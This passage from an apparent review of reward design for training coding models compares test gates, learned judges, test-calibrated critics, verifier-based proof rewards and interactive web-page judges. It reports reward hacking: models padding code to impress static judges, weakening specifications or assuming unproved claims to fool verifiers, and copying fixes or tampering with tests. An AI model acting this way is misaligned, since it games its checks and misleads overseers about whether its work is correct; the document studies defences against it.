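Kadam then reran ten techniques with equal computing budgets. On the two models that started out most accurate, the analyser method lowered success on HumanEval's extended tests by up to 9.94 points, even though it required code to pass the public tests. The loss did not appear on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so it may be partly specific to HumanEval, which many models have probably seen. The analyser method revises a model's finished code and doesn't train the model, but the result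 shows how code can pass visible tests and still fail hidden ones.

The other weakness of a gate is that it provides no training signal when every attempt fails. *What Broke & Why* recommends starting with imitation, giving partial credit, or beginning with easier tasks. Each has drawbacks. Imitation can teach the model cheats from the examples, as the *Countdown-Code* experiments showed, and partial credit for passing some tests can reward a program that is far from correct.

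### Judges that learn from test results

A learned judge can supply the missing signal if it predicts correctness instead of judging polish. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built such a judge for agents that repair software projects. It reads the full record of an attempt and answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the attempt solved the problem. Its score $s$ is the probability it gives to "yes". The researchers labelled the training examples by running tests, without using human preferences.

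During reinforcement learning they combined the judge with tests:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass,} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent did not finish,} \\ s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This sum uses equal weights, which are just enough to stop a failed attempt from outscoring a successful one. When every attempt fails, the judge's score alone determines which ones are reinforced. This judge should favour the attempts that came closest to working, but relying on a judge that scored polish would be dangerous.

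| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 54.8% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 51.8% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Judge only | not stated | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests replaced by a poorly calibrated judge | not stated | 21.0% | 15.0% |

The combination also did best on two other benchmarks. A three-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is only 15 tasks out of 500, but the results agree across five benchmarks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The agent trained with the judge alone improved faster at first than the one trained with tests, then fell behind on SWE-bench Verified, probably because the judge's mistakes mattered more as the agent improved.

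Shum and colleagues compared two early judges that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was stable with one but collapsed with the other. The second judge was worse at separating successes from failures across all attempts, and its confidence was a much poorer guide to how often it was right. A developer who tested the judges only on picking the best attempt would have missed this difference.

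Judges also need to see enough of the work. With a context limit of 32,000 tokens, the judge could read only 12.5% of the attempts in full. With 128,000 tokens, it could read 99.5% in full, and it chose correctly among 32 attempts 73.0% of the time, up from 67.4%. Human reviewers who see only a closing summary are limited in a similar way to the judge with the smaller context.

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, go further and train the judge alongside the coding model, so that it keeps learning about the programs the model currently writes. Their critic writes a short diagnosis of each program and then predicts whether it will pass. The training signal for program $i$ is

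$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i.$$

Here $A_i$ is the usual GRPO adjustment from the tests, $S_i$ is the critic's score standardised in the same way, and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight of 0.5. The value $\rho$, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how well the critic's ranking of the group matches the test results.

Suppose four programs have test results 1, 1, 0, 0 and the critic scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Then $\rho$ is 0.89, and the adjustments become +1.57, +1.28, −1.28 and −1.57. The model still learns to prefer the passing programs, but it learns most from the programs with the most extreme critic scores. If the critic's ranking were unrelated to the test results, $\rho$ would be near zero and only the tests would count. If the critic ranked the programs backwards, $\rho$ and every $S_i$ would both change sign, so the adjustments would stay the same. A persuasive program that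 gets a high critic score but fails the tests therefore gains little.

With Qwen3-8B, ExecuCritic averaged 48.3% on six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for training on tests alone. It resolved 18.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 14.6%, and the gains held across three training runs. Both systems could run several candidate programs before answering, and ExecuCritic ran about half as many as the system it was compared with. Removing the critic from training lowered the average to 45.2%. Keeping the critic but always trusting it fully gave 46.0%, so most of the benefit depended on checking the critic against the tests.

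An untrained critic, given only a prompt, often predicted that plausible but wrong programs would pass. A hurried human reviewer might make the same mistake. Training the critic on test results reduced it, but the critic can't correct the tests it learns from. If the tests never include a repeated largest value, a well-trained critic will learn that `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes. The critic also adds little to training when every attempt fails, because a ranking can't match results that are all the same. Cao and He saw no reward hacking, but they did not test the method against a model trying to exploit the critic.

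### Rewarding proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every input, unlike a test suite. A program verifier automatically checks that a program satisfies a formal specification by breaking that claim into smaller proof obligations and checking each one. For `second_largest`, the specification could require the result to be in the list and below the maximum, with no element between the two. The verifier would reject `sorted(xs)[-2]` because the result can equal the maximum, even if nobody had thought to test `[5, 5, 3]`.

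Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used such a verifier to provide a training reward. They had to solve two problems that also arise with test rewards. Nearly every attempt fails at first, so a pass-or-fail reward gives the model little to learn from. A model can also cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove.

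They dealt with the first problem by giving credit for the weighted share of obligations proved. They fixed the list of obligations before each attempt, so a model couldn't improve its share by setting itself easier ones. For the second, they used an audit to compare the specification with the original and check for unproved assumptions. The resulting scores fall into bands.

| Submission | Score |
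|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

This ordering works like a gate, except that honest failures still earn different amounts. On DafnyBench, a set of programs written for verification, the model wrote verified code for 93.5% of unseen tasks, up from 66.1%. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached only 71.0%. Li and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from partial credit for tests passed, so the difference may depend on what earns the credit. Proving an obligation establishes something about all inputs, while passing an easy test may establish very little.

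The agents also improved on ordinary software. On problems from SWE-bench Verified, they had to write a proof and a repair for the real project. The share of unseen problems whose repair passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

A proof gives the strongest protection against bugs that tests miss, but only where someone has written down exactly what the program should do. For the SWE-bench problems, the specifications had a median length of 117 lines, and the proofs were about a separate Python program that captured the required behaviour, not the project itself. If the specification didn't require distinct values, the verifier would certify code with the duplicate bug. A proof also doesn't show whether the code is readable or solves the user's actual problem.

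### Judging a web page by using it

Formal specifications are of little use for a web page, where much of what people want is visual. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, describes model judges for such tasks. The first kind was a static judge that examined the source code and screenshots, then scored the page against a checklist averaging 26 items, including function, content and layout.

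The static judges ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation with human ratings between 0.81 and 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons between pages. Errors on individual pages can average out when a benchmark ranks models, but training rewards each page separately. Shum and colleagues' two judges also showed that a judge can be good enough for evaluation and still be a poor reward.

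When the Qwen Team used static judges for reinforcement learning, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. The judges couldn't detect whether the extra code did anything. This is close to the worry that coding models learn to please reviewers, except that the reviewer here was a model instead of a person.

To solve this, the team had one model read the request and write a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. Software carried out the actions in a real browser and recorded what happened. A judge model then scored frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist. Training with this judge gave better test scores than training with either static version, and code length stayed stable.

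The result supports the earlier evidence on reviewers and users that judging after seeing the outcome is safer than judging by appearance. The type of judge is the likely cause of the difference, because the judges were compared within one training set-up. However, the team doesn't publish figures for the size of the difference. The judge also sees only what the planned actions reveal, so a page that breaks when someone presses an unexpected key could still earn full marks.

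The team also used the interactive judge separately to select training examples. An unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four answers to each request, and the team trained the model to imitate the ones the judge preferred. Its score in the company's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, so in this case the judge's preferences led to pages that people also liked better.

### Helping people find the bug

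Developers can also improve the reward that comes from human preferences. CriticGPT, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2024, writes criticisms of code to help people find bugs. Cao and He cite it as evidence that critics trained on labelled examples can rival much larger judges that lack such training.

An accurate critic improves a preference reward only if reviewers act on its warnings. Of the 100 hurried readers in the running example, 70 chose the buggy `second_largest`, which gave it a reward 0.85 higher than the correct version. Suppose a critic warns them that the buggy version returns 5 for `[5, 5, 3]`, and half of the 70 try it and change their minds. The correct version then wins 65 to 35 and gets a reward 0.62 higher than the buggy one, with no reviewer retraining or new test suite.

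A false warning about the correct version could lead reviewers to choose the incorrect one. The risk is smaller if each warning includes an input that the reviewer can run, because the reviewer can then check the critic's claim instead of trusting it. If the critic only describes a supposed flaw, the reviewer has to judge another persuasive explanation.

Later work suggests two more improvements. The Qwen Team found that its checklists made human evaluators agree more with one another and made them less likely to prefer impressive pages that didn't work. This is an easy change, since it affects only what people look for. A detector like the one Yang and colleagues built could also flag unfaithful claims in agents' reports before users or raters react to them.

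None of this shows what a model learns when it trains on the choices of people with better tools. The tools might make the reward more accurate. But training would also reward code with errors that both the reviewer and the critic miss, and those errors could become more common even as the total number of errors falls. Someone could test this by repeating the experiment by Wen and colleagues with two groups of reviewers, one with a critic and one without, and training a separate copy of the model on each group's judgements.

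### What each mixture prevents

Any mixture of preference and test rewards still needs a check that is independent of the reward. The table includes the Qwen Team's behaviour monitor, which penalised suspicious actions during training. It leaves out Span-KTO because the team compared that method with imitation, not with test rewards.

| Mixture | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Strength of evidence |
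|---|---|---|---|
| Tests plus a quality score, with more than half the weight on tests | A failed program outscoring a passing one | Training on polish alone when every attempt fails | Good evidence of the danger: Fan and colleagues saw the quality score inflate in a controlled test on one small model |
| Quality score only after tests pass | Polish making up for a failed test | Bonuses for polished bugs that pass; no signal when every attempt fails | Moderate: the same controlled test, with similar reports from two other tasks |
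| Tests plus a judge trained on test results | Lack of guidance on hard tasks | Mistakes by the judge, which can make training collapse | Moderate: Shum and colleagues' gains on five benchmarks, with one starting model |
| Critic weighted by its agreement with tests | An unreliable critic steering the model | Bugs that the tests miss | Moderate: gains on several models in one study, with repeated runs on one of them |
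| Proofs plus an audit of the specification | Bugs on untested inputs; weakened specifications | Mistakes in the specification; poor readability | Strong where formal specifications exist, with some evidence from real projects |
| Tests plus a behaviour monitor | Copying fixes and tampering with tests | Tricks that the monitor doesn't recognise | Strong on direction, weaker on size, because the same monitor measured the result |
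| Judge that operates the program | Padding code to impress a judge that only reads it | Faults that its actions don't trigger | Suggestive: internal comparisons by one company |
| Human choices made with a critic or checklist | Some bugs and broken features that reviewers would overlook | False warnings; errors that both reviewer and critic miss | Weak as a training method: the evidence concerns the judging, not the models trained on it |
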